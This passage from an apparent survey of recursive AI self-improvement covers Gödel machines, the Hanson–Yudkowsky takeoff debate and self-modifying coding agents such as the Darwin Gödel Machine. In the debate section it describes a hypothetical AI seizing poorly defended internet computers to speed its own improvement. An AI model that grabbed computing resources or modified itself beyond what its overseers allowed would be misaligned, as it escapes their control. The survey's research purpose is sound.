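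Yampolskiy also judged searches of this kind theoretically optimal but not feasible in practice. As an alternative, he described a system with enough scientific competence to engineer and test its own replacement. He added that Nivel and Thórisson rejected proofs of correctness for self-programming and considered experiment the only tractable method.

### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, led the main attempt to build a Gödel machine. By 2011 he and Schmidhuber had built a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, to run the first version. *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013) is an interview with Steunebrink about the project, which he was then working on with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute).

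Steunebrink's system, Sleight, gave a running program access to its own code, its variables and the record of its unfinished tasks. Sleight divided the program's work into tiny blocks and allowed an interruption between any two. This gave the program about 50 million chances a second to inspect or change itself on an ordinary desktop computer. The program could easily cripple itself, but it could not crash the virtual machine.

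Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved. He was still working on a formal description of how Sleight executes code, which the program would need to prove anything about its own behaviour. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work. They are usually designed to reason about something that does not change, whereas a Gödel machine's prover is part of the running program it reasons about.

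Löb's theorem was another possible obstacle. It implies that a consistent system of the relevant kind cannot prove, as a general rule, that everything it proves is true. Suppose a Gödel machine considers switching to a slightly different proof searcher, which will make only changes it has proved useful. To justify the switch in the natural way, the machine would have to infer that those changes will be useful because the new searcher has proved it. The machine cannot make that inference in general, even if the new searcher uses the same axioms.

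This could affect even Schmidhuber's own example of an easy proof. He thought a machine might readily prove that doubling the speed of part of its searcher was worth the small effort. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good, and the machine may have no general proof that they will be. Speeding up the problem solver, as in the example of the million steps, avoids this difficulty. The improvements that matter most for recursive self-improvement may therefore be among the hardest to prove worthwhile.

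Steunebrink doubted that someone could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait for superintelligence. He thought people might need to spend a long time interacting with their AI systems, testing and correcting them, much as parents and schools do with children. That is close to Goertzel's plan for Novamente. As a hedge, Steunebrink was also working with Thórisson on AERA, an architecture meant to grow steadily from a small starting program.

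In 2013 the Gödel machine was still under construction. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working program of any design that recursively improved itself. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) described a different system, Holon, which works out the properties of a whole from those of its parts.

### The software proofs of 2026

By 2006, people had often asked Schmidhuber whether automated theorem proving was too hard for his design to work. AI systems of the time could not prove nontrivial theorems without human help at the crucial points. He answered that important proofs already depended on automated search, and that people and Gödel machines faced the same basic limits.

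The objection is much weaker now. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how agents running the AI model Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the theorem in eleven days in August 2026. The agents drew on existing mathematics, but the only line of the formal proof that people wrote was the statement of the goal.

AI systems have also proved facts about real programs, which is closer to what a Gödel machine must do. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Such work had previously taken experts years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs show 239 test programs will finish without crashing or making a memory error, for inputs smaller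 than 64 megabytes and under a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system.

The proofs are very long. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total in its title. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proof for an 18,000-instruction program at about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction.

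In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved more ambitious properties of the software behind the messaging service Signal, including that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines describe the processor and define "secure", and people guided the agent that wrote the definitions. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) likewise used leading AI models with expert guidance to prove how a complete program behaves on the most common type of desktop processor.

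Much like Schmidhuber's design, these projects combine a searcher that may propose anything with strict rules about what counts as a proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) notes that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and make the model try again. A Gödel machine could use such a model in place of its nearly blind searcher, and might then find in days a proof that would otherwise take billions of years. But people built these models by other means, at great expense, before the models could prove anything of this kind, so a Gödel machine that depended on one would be an example of the late view.

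A proof that a program won't crash is also much easier to state than a proof that a rewrite will raise future utility. The first needs only a fixed program and a definition of a crash that people can check, while the second depends on how the world will respond for as long as the machine runs, what the new program will do to itself, and what the old program would have found if the machine had waited. If the searcher is a language model, the machine may also have to prove how well an altered model will search, and nobody has a specification for a language model's billions of parameters comparable to the one for a processor.

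Even in ordinary software, the value of a proof depends on the specification. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million test runs of a program with a machine-checked proof found no memory errors in the application's code, but did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. For a Gödel machine, this means writing down the utility function and a true description of the environment.

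Builders could require proof of something weaker than Schmidhuber did. They might let an AI replace one of its routines only after proving that the new version gives the same results, or that it leaves the shutdown code unchanged. The 2026 work makes such requirements look practical for conventional code, including much of the scaffold, the program that gives a language model its tools, memory and instructions. The requirements would prevent some kinds of damage, but people or tests would still have to judge whether a change had made the system more intelligent.

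## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008: when self-improvement repays its cost

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worth more than further searching. Most AI developers can't prove such a thing, but they face a similar choice, because effort spent on enabling a system to improve itself can't go toward improving it directly. Whether self-improvement is worth the effort depends on how much the system can do with each improvement it gets.

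Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about self-improvement in 1998 and again in blog posts in November and December 2008. The posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a leap in ability within a single AI over weeks or hours. Yudkowsky thought Hanson objected mainly to the leap being confined to one system, but Hanson said the speed was the hardest part to believe.

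### Recursion and the critical point

Yudkowsky began by describing the layers of work behind any solved problem. A person who writes a chess program uses knowledge of chess, general methods such as mathematics, and a brain that evolved by natural selection. Knowledge can improve the methods, and the methods can produce more knowledge, but neither rewires the brain.

Suppose someone asks a sophisticated AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories. The AI can treat this like any other problem, but because it uses such a procedure itself, it can install its answer and work on the next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky called this recursion, and he complained that people failed to distinguish it from farming or science.

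Yudkowsky compared the difference to two ways of owning a bond. An owner who spends the interest receives $10 a year, or $30 after three years. An owner who buys more bonds with the interest earns interest on those too. Reinvesting changes the equation from *y = mt* to *dy/dt = my*, so growth becomes exponential instead of linear. As in 1998, he used equations only to argue that past trends were a poor guide, not to predict a real AI.

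Yudkowsky expected the self-improvement loop either to "flatline" or to "blow up". For an AI to improve at a pace that people would find normal, its returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, and he thought that very unlikely.

Turing had compared ideas in a mind with neutrons in an atomic pile, and Yudkowsky used a similar comparison to show how small a difference can separate the two outcomes. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to, and it corresponds to the feedback multiplier, *r*. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes how Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. The team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, and each time the neutron level rose and then settled. The reaction would have died away with *k* at 0.9994, but when *k* reached 1.0006, the neutron level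 doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

The doubling took two minutes only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. If all of them had come out at once, the same *k* would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. How fast an AI improved would likewise depend on how long each round of self-improvement took.

Yudkowsky thought extra hardware could push an AI past the critical point, as extra uranium does for a reactor. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that the changes it had already identified would take fifty years. If it took over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rented more, it might get ten thousand times the computing power and improve perhaps ten times as fast. Each later improvement to its code would also be worth more, because it would run on all of that hardware. But he did not expect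 more hardware to help an AI that was merely stupid, and said he would not fear Cyc, Lenat's database of common sense, on a computer the size of the Moon.

Yudkowsky gave EURISKO as an example of a loop that fell short, because it made a few useful changes to its own rules and then stopped making progress. An optimizing compiler run on itself does even less. He argued that both programs were built by human intelligence, and that their own ability was so much weaker that they could improve themselves only a little further. Each could also make only a few kinds of improvement.

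Goertzel could have agreed with most of this. Yudkowsky wrote that a new AI would be a "baby" that would stall almost immediately if left to improve itself, so its programmers would have to drive its progress. He expected the real takeoff once the AI could do AI theory as researchers do, and could rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as its own code. But he thought the AI might reach that point through a cascade that started at a more primitive level. By 2008, that possibility was the main difference between his position and the late view.

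Yudkowsky also described what he thought could and could not happen:

- Programmers with only partial insight might build a mind that was less intelligent than they were but much faster. Its *k* could pass 1, and it could then improve itself to superintelligence.
- Researchers might push a mind that could hardly modify itself all the way to average human ability. He thought this less likely and said it would count against him to some degree.
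- Programmers with deep insight might build a mind that could check each change to itself before making it. He saw no other way to make such an AI safe.
- Researchers should not be able to push a mostly unmodifying AI smoothly past the level of a very intelligent person without setting off an explosion.

The second and fourth items make his view easier to test than it was in 1998. If people can reach human-level AI by improving the systems themselves, self-modification is not necessary to reach it, whatever effect self-modification has afterwards.

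### Hanson's case for content and small innovations

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to keep improving them in private until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools had always helped improve other tools, but by his count this had substantially raised the world's growth rate no more than three times.

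The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. It had many years' head start on some of the most important tools of the century, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools.

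Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed some key insight, and doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped him much. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team's AI would not need such a community when a small team's tools did.

Yudkowsky largely attributed Engelbart's failure to weak feedback. The team's tools could not improve the brains that used them, whereas an AI can improve the part of itself that makes the improvements. That difference is real, but it doesn't make the feedback strong. Engelbart had a highly skilled team and still gained little from the feedback loop. A primitive AI might have a more direct loop but find far fewer improvements to make.

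Hanson's second argument concerned the source of an AI's ability. Yudkowsky had praised EURISKO and said that Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc. Hanson replied, much as he had in 1998, that anyone who thought Lenat had built the best AI system ever should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it. Lenat and his colleague Guha wrote in 1993 that researchers could make only limited progress by adjusting an empty architecture, and that content was the bottleneck. If so, a system gains little from access to its own code, because most of its ability comes from its content.

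Yudkowsky answered that Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English name inside it with a random string. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, while Cyc would be left with little more than some simple mathematics. Hanson objected that people could not converse either if someone replaced every word they heard or spoke.

Large language models have since provided evidence that partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. They get much of their ability from enormous amounts of text, which fits Hanson's emphasis on content. But a general learning method extracted that content, and better architectures made the method work, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Lenat had planned for people to enter the content by hand. Neither the learning from text nor the better architectures required the models to modify themselves.

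In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds to cities. The land around New York was worth trillions of dollars because of how people had organised what stood on it, but nobody understood that organisation deeply. He did not expect a theory of cities that would let someone design a vastly better one from scratch. Cities work because people have got many details right, and he thought the same was true of minds. He thought the parts of a mind depend on one another in too many ways for anyone to redesign it completely.

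This is a good argument against expecting one great leap, but less clearly one against starting early. If progress comes from thousands of small improvements, an AI that could make some of them with little effort might be useful long before it understood its whole design. Yudkowsky had described such work in his early epochs, though he expected it to contribute little.

The two also disagreed about whether improvements would spread from one AI to others. As Yudkowsky described Hanson's view, many specialised AIs would trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy would speed up together. Yudkowsky thought AIs would be too different to share much. He argued that even two copies of the same program, on seeing their first apple, might each form a concept the other couldn't read. By 2013 he had moved slightly towards Hanson's view, after open-source chess programs had progressed faster by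 sharing improvements.

Sharing ideas affects the order of work because a project gains less from improving its own system if it can copy better ideas from other projects. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* adds a condition to the usual argument that a self-improving AI would pull away from its rivals. Self-improvement must be the fastest route to progress, not just a fast one.

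### Returns on reinvested thought

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky restated the dispute in economic terms. An AI invests thinking, which may produce a larger, faster or better-designed mind that can do more thinking. The question is how large the return is and whether it stays large when the AI reinvests it. The philosopher David Chalmers had already stated one possible answer, the "proportionality thesis", that a given increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

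Yudkowsky sketched three possibilities:

- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Easy improvements run out, and each further gain takes far more work than the last. People may build AIs as able as the best scientists, but making them much better is not worth the cost.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AIs gradually take over more of the world's research, and growth speeds up. No single AI contributes more than a tiny part. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
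- **Explosion (*k* well above 1, with quick returns).** One AI reinvests its gains in better code and more hardware without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

In Yudkowsky's version of the fizzle, the return grows only as the logarithm of the work done. In an invented example, 1,000 units of work would return about 6.908 units. Reinvesting those would raise the return to about 6.915, and reinvesting again would change it by less than a thousandth of a unit, so the AI could continue forever and gain almost nothing more.

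Several things could keep returns higher. One discovery may lead to others, and an insight into a problem's structure may save the AI from searching blindly. More hardware makes every later improvement to the code more valuable. But the AI might also reach a part of the design space where improvements are scarce, or have to wait for slow work in the physical world.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns need not collapse came from evolution. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and human ancestors did not need ten times as long for each advance. The difficulty natural selection faced therefore did not seem to rise steeply on the way to human intelligence. In the earlier debate, Hanson had replied that a factor of four was far from enough to show this. He also distrusted theories devised for the distant future, and wanted them shown to work first on familiar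 cases with plenty of data.

Even if Yudkowsky was right about evolution, the evidence tells us more about the later stages of AI than the early ones. Natural selection stayed roughly the same while the brains it produced got better, so its record may show that better designs were not too hard to find, but not how soon a weak mind becomes good at finding them itself.

The paper addresses that question in a section on the least capable AI that could set off an explosion. Yudkowsky noted that natural selection produced human intelligence without being able to do computer science, so in principle the process needs very little sophistication. But that may have taken between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms. An AI that searched more intelligently than evolution, though less intelligently than a computer scientist, might need far fewer attempts. Unlike evolution, it could also use each gain immediately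 in its next search.

But Yudkowsky also considered that mice might do no better than chance at modifying mice. In that case, people would have to keep improving the AI until it could do computer science about as well as they could. This is the late view, and he had no evidence to rule it out. He thought that an AI equal to a very fast John von Neumann, able to pursue many lines of research at once, would surely set off an intelligence explosion if anything could.

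His own median estimate was that it would take much more than an improved compiler or genetic algorithm but significantly less than the fast von Neumann, though he said this rested mostly on ignorance. He added that a careful project would choose to wait, because it would want its AI to have a good understanding of itself before changing anything important. He expected waiting to be a significant handicap against less careful rivals.

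### When the machinery pays for itself

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly about whether *k* would exceed 1. A project deciding when to begin self-modification has an easier question to answer, which a simple calculation can illustrate.

Suppose each unit of human work produces one unit of improvement directly, and the feedback multiplier, *r*, stays at some value below 1. One unit of human work yields, in total:

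**1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)**

The system can find the further improvements only if it has the machinery for self-modification, such as a readable copy of its own code and a way to test changes. Let *f* be the share of human effort that goes into building and maintaining that machinery. Only 1 − *f* is left for direct improvement, so the output is:

**(1 − f)/(1 − r)**

A project that does without the machinery gets an output of 1. The machinery therefore pays only when *r* is greater than *f*. If it takes a fifth of the effort, so that *f* = 0.2, the results are:

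| Feedback multiplier, *r* | Output | Compared with no machinery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 0.89 | A loss |
| 0.2 | 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1.0 | Break-even |
| 0.5 | 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 | A gain |

Self-modification can therefore be useful even when *r* is far too low for an explosion. In this model, *r* is also the share of all improvement that comes from the system rather than from people. In Yudkowsky's second epoch, when the AI barely speeds up the project, *r* would be close to zero.

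On the late view, *r* is near zero in any weak system, so almost any effort put into the machinery is a net loss. A supporter of the early view can answer that *r* is already greater than *f*, or that adding the machinery later would take more work than maintaining it from the start. The Alignment Forum entry *recursive self improvement* gives the second answer, suggesting that self-improvement would be harder for systems not designed for it, such as neural networks and Cyc.

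A longer example shows how much work the later conversion has to take before starting early is better. Suppose a project does one unit of human work a year for ten years. The multiplier is 0.05 for the first five years and 0.5 for the last five, and *f* is 0.2 whenever the machinery is in place. A project that has the machinery throughout gets about 0.84 units a year and then 1.6, or about 12.2 in total. A project that adds it halfway gets 1 unit a year and then 1.6, or 13 in total, minus the work needed to convert the system. On these figures, starting early is better only if the conversion would take more than about 0.8 units, or between nine and ten months of the project's work.

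The model keeps *r* constant, but a system may use up its easy improvements. If *r* starts at 0.5 and halves with each round, the output in the third row of the table falls from 1.6 to about 1.3. The model also assumes that no change does harm. If a system finds 0.5 units of good changes for each unit gained, but its bad changes cancel 0.35 units, the net multiplier is only 0.15 and the machinery is again a net loss. EURISKO would probably have done worse without Lenat to remove its bad rules.

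The calculation also leaves out what builders learn from early practice, which might raise *r* later. It compares self-modification only with ordinary human work, although the project might do better to buy hardware or copy its rivals. Some rounds of improvement may also need things that better code can't supply. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, a 2026 survey of opinion, Matthew Barnett of the company Mechanize points to bottlenecks in data and computing power.

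### What deep learning did to the argument

By 2022, neural networks trained on large amounts of data had become the leading approach to AI, and some researchers wondered why Yudkowsky's institute had cared so much about self-improvement. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger replied that the idea had mostly been meant to show that AI could go far beyond human ability, which many people then denied. They said that seed AI had been Yudkowsky's "top guess" before deep learning, but that the larger argument never depended on it.

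Soares and Bensinger did concede that people might "fumble their way" to a dangerously capable AI before it did much self-improvement, though they still thought self-improvement might matter early. No method worked very well in 2003, so they thought it had been reasonable then to expect that researchers would first have to understand intelligence, and could then build a small, clean system to take over the work of improving itself. Instead, researchers found methods that produced a lot of intelligence without much understanding.

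One reader objected that this played down the history, since around 2006 the institute had said on its website that it was seeking funds to create a recursively self-improving AI. The objection is sound, because Yudkowsky's papers from 2001 and 2002 describe seed AI as something the institute meant to build.

Soares and Bensinger also cited AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself and far surpassed human players. They took its success as support for Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate, since it used none of the knowledge people had gathered about the games over centuries. It is good evidence that an AI can quickly overtake accumulated human knowledge, at least where it can generate its own practice. This counts against Hanson's expectation of slow progress, but it doesn't support early self-modification, because AlphaZero's learning method stayed fixed.

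Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who commented at length on the post, disputed Yudkowsky's idea that a special sense for code might let an AI overtake people at programming early. He pointed out that the AI systems then learning to write code worked much as people do, with the same tools and no new sense. He saw no reason for AI to become good at AI research much sooner than at other skilled work, and thought it would surpass people at many other tasks first.

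This removes one of the main reasons for expecting *r* to be high in an otherwise weak system. If ordinary training on human code is enough to produce a good programmer, a project has little reason to design a special faculty for self-modification at the start. A sense for code might still be useful, since nobody had built one to test.

Christiano also thought the threshold at *k* = 1 explained very little. Even a weak system might pass it, and the interesting question was how long each improvement took. If *k* is 1.1, the gain per round grows by a factor of about 2.6 over ten rounds, but those rounds could take ten days or ten years.

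Soares replied that self-improvement was not central to his disagreement with Christiano. He expected sudden jumps for other reasons, such as whatever had separated human ancestors from chimpanzees. He also thought self-improvement would be easier to start in a clean design than in a huge, opaque neural network, so self-improvement might not matter until late. Another commenter argued that even an opaque network has an advantage over a brain, because an AI could experiment on a copy of its own network. It could try a change comparable to adding 80% more neurons to each part of the cortex, which nobody can do to a person.

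Christiano made a forecast that would help distinguish the two views. He expected that by the time AI was doubling the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields. If so, self-improvement would accelerate visibly, in systems that people already used for many other purposes.

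## Coding agents that rewrite their own code, 2023 to 2026

Language models have made it possible to try self-modification with systems of different ability. A coding agent consists of a language model and its scaffold, the program around it. Because the scaffold is code, researchers can ask the agent to improve it. They can then repeat this with weaker and stronger models. If self-modification adds little until a system is fairly capable, it should fail with the weaker models.

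This is the closest anyone has come to directly testing the early and late views, but it doesn't cover the whole dispute. The agents used language models already trained by other means, so even the weakest started with far more knowledge of programming than EURISKO had.

### STOP: an improver that works on itself

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind. The models it used are now long out of date, but few later experiments compare models so directly.

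STOP starts with a short program called an improver. The improver takes a piece of code and a way to score it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the version with the highest score. Because the improver is also a piece of code, it can work on itself. For that it needs a way to score improvers, and STOP uses the average score of the programs that an improver produces:

**û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over a set of tasks**

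Here *I* is the improver, *L* is the language model, *s* is a starting solution to a task, and *u* is the scoring function for that task. In each round, the current improver rewrites its own code to try to raise this average:

**Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)**

In the main task, a program had to learn from labeled examples how to label new strings of ten bits. The correct label depended on whether a hidden subset of the string's bits contained an odd or even number of ones, but some of the examples were labeled wrongly. The language model saw the improver's code but not the task, so it could not tailor the improver to that task.

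With GPT-4, the improver got better on average over the first few rounds. An improved version also beat the original on five tasks that weren't used to develop it. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a task that involved assigning facilities to locations.

With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the same loop made the improver worse on average. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 produced a gain of at least 3%. GPT-3.5 was much worse than GPT-4 at improving the improver, even though it did about as well on the puzzle itself. The original improver scored 65% with GPT-3.5 and 61% with GPT-4. The GPT-4 score was lower mainly because GPT-4 more often wrote elaborate programs that ran out of time.

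Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 usually proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them too simply or incorrectly. One of its improvers replaced strings in a few random lines, which did little damage to a short solution but ruined the improver's own longer code. When most changes were harmful, the loop could also select an improver that returned its input unchanged, which stopped progress. Mixtral's improver declined more slowly because many of its changes were harmless, such as better documentation.

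### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP kept one improver at a time, so a bad change could spoil every later round. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept a growing archive of agents instead. They also replaced the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with tests on coding problems. Their system works as follows:

1. **Archive.** The archive starts with one simple agent. It has a language model, a tool for running commands, and a tool for viewing and editing whole files.
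2. **Parent.** The system picks an agent at random, favouring those that score well and have few working offspring.
3. **Proposal.** A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
4. **Self-modification.** The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
5. **Testing.** The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one benchmark the best agents go on to a total of 200.
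6. **Retention.** The system keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to a weight, *w*:

**w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)**

The agent's score *a* is the fraction of tasks it solves, and *n* is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5 with no offspring and 0.05 with nine. An agent that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no offspring also has a weight of about 0.05. The search therefore returns to weak agents after exploring the strong ones, and a weak agent may contain an idea that becomes useful later.

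Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the changes in both cases. To find out which parts of the design mattered, they also ran versions without them:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
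| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

The Polyglot scores in the table are for 50 tasks. On the whole benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The useful changes let the agents view part of a file, replace a single passage, make several attempts at a task, and have a model choose the best one.

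The score on SWE-bench rose by 19 points when the starting agent made every change, and by 30 when improved agents made the changes. About 37% of the 30-point gain therefore came from having better improvers, and the same calculation gives about 42% on Polyglot. In the simple model of reinvested improvement, this corresponds to a feedback multiplier, *r*, of roughly 0.4, which is high enough to be useful but well below 1. The estimate is crude, because the runs are noisy and a point may be easier to gain at a score of 20% than at 45%.

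More direct evidence also suggests that the agents became better at changing themselves. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change.

The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version with a fixed improver cost about $10,000. That version gained more points per dollar, but its progress soon tapered off, so spending more on it might not have raised its score to match the full run's.

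The improvements carried over to other models unevenly. The best SWE-bench scaffold solved 59.5% of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19% for the original scaffold, and 33% with o3-mini, compared with 23%. But the best Polyglot scaffold, which the system had developed by testing agents with o3-mini, scored only 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 35.6% for the original. Some of the improvements were probably specific to the model used in developing them.

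### Better guidance for the search

Later systems kept the archive but changed how the search uses it. The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing agents' scores with the best results among their descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was only 0.285 on SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot.

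This supports Goertzel's doubt that programming skill is enough for self-improvement, since an agent must also judge which changes are worth making. But the low correlations are partly to be expected, because all the agents in a run use the same models, and correlations tend to be weaker among agents of similar ability.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by pooling its test results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 5 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 8 of 20, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 14 of 20. A has the better score on its own, but the pooled results are 13 of 30 for A and 18 of 30 for B, so the system is more likely to choose B as the parent of a new agent. The system also decides separately when to create an agent and when to test one, so it avoids testing poor agents at length.

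Wang and colleagues compared their Huxley-Gödel Machine with the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, another self-improving coding agent. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as having the agent with the best test results so far make the next change to the code. All three systems started with the same agent, which solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA 50%, although errors stopped SICA's self-modification less than halfway through. The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved only two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it had a clearer advantage in computing time, using 517 processor-hours compared with 1,231.

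In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score of an agent using GPT-5-mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. The researchers then paired the improved scaffold with GPT-5, a stronger model, and tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark. It solved 57% of the tasks, compared with 56.7% for the best human-designed agent with officially checked results. When they excluded tasks that had also appeared in the first benchmark, the human-designed agent was ahead by one task.

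*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported larger gains from giving agents more evidence about their mistakes. In the earlier systems, an agent bases each change on the record of one failure. In this one, it can also compare its attempts at two different tasks, or its attempt with that of an agent from another branch of the archive. One agent had learned to treat the tests as an exact statement of the names, values and error messages a program must use. An agent from another branch adopted the habit after studying the first agent's successful attempt.

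The Mendel Gödel Machine, using the fairly small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2% in 24 self-modifications. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% with the same number of self-modifications and tests. The Mendel Gödel Machine's best agent then solved 210 of the full benchmark's 225 tasks (93.3%). When Liu and colleagues ran that agent's scaffold with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it solved 96.9%.

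The improvement was smaller on SWE-bench, where the score rose from 68.3% to 78.3%, a gain of six tasks out of 60. The scaffold developed on Polyglot also raised scores on two harder benchmarks that were not used to develop it, from 16.7% to 26.7% on one and from 41.7% to 55% on the other. This is good evidence that the agents had learned something general about programming. But Liu and colleagues could afford few repeated runs, and they caution that some of the public test material may have been in the models' training data.

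### Letting the improvement procedure change

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can rewrite their own tools and instructions but not the step that proposes what to change. This design works reasonably well for programming, because an agent that programs better is often better at editing itself. It would work less well for poetry, since writing better poems would not help an agent rewrite its code.

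In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the part that performs tasks and the part that makes improvements into one program that could edit both. Although nobody had designed the program's improvement procedure for coding, its score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

The system also learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. Its accuracy rose from zero to 71%, compared with 59% for a hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, but the difference was not statistically significant. The starting score of zero makes the progress look larger than it was, because the initial agent failed to give its answers in the required format. But when the researchers prevented the part of the system that makes improvements from changing, the typical score after 100 rounds was still zero.

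A transfer experiment tested more directly whether the programs had become better at making improvements. The researchers took programs that had developed on paper review and on designing rewards for training robots, and gave them the new task of marking solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They let the part that makes improvements work for 50 rounds without changing that part itself. The median score rose from zero to 63%, but stayed at zero with the original version of that part. Transferring only the improving part gave a gain of 62 points, compared with 10 for transferring only the part that performed tasks.

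The programs had therefore learned something about how to improve, not just how to judge papers or train robots. Their additions included a record of scores across versions and a memory of what earlier changes had done. This is recursive self-improvement as defined here, because some gains made the system better at finding others. EURISKO did something similar when it wrote rules against its own mistakes, but *Hyperagents* measures the effect and shows that it carries over to a new subject.

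The advantage was much smaller in a longer run. After 200 rounds in which the part that makes improvements could also change, programs with earlier experience scored 64% and those starting afresh scored 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Earlier self-improvement had given the experienced programs a head start, but there was no clear evidence that it had raised the highest score they could reach. The researchers say they have not shown self-improvement that speeds itself up.

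### Models that write their own training data

All these systems change the scaffold but not the language model. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model writes a "self-edit", such as notes on a passage it has read, and then trains on what it wrote. The researchers test the updated model and reward self-edits that improve its results, so the model gradually learns to write more useful training material.

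In one experiment, the model answered questions about a passage it could no longer see. It got 33.5% right after training on the passage alone and 47% after also training on notes, called self-edits, that it had learned to write through SEAL. The method is slow because judging each self-edit requires training and testing a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds.

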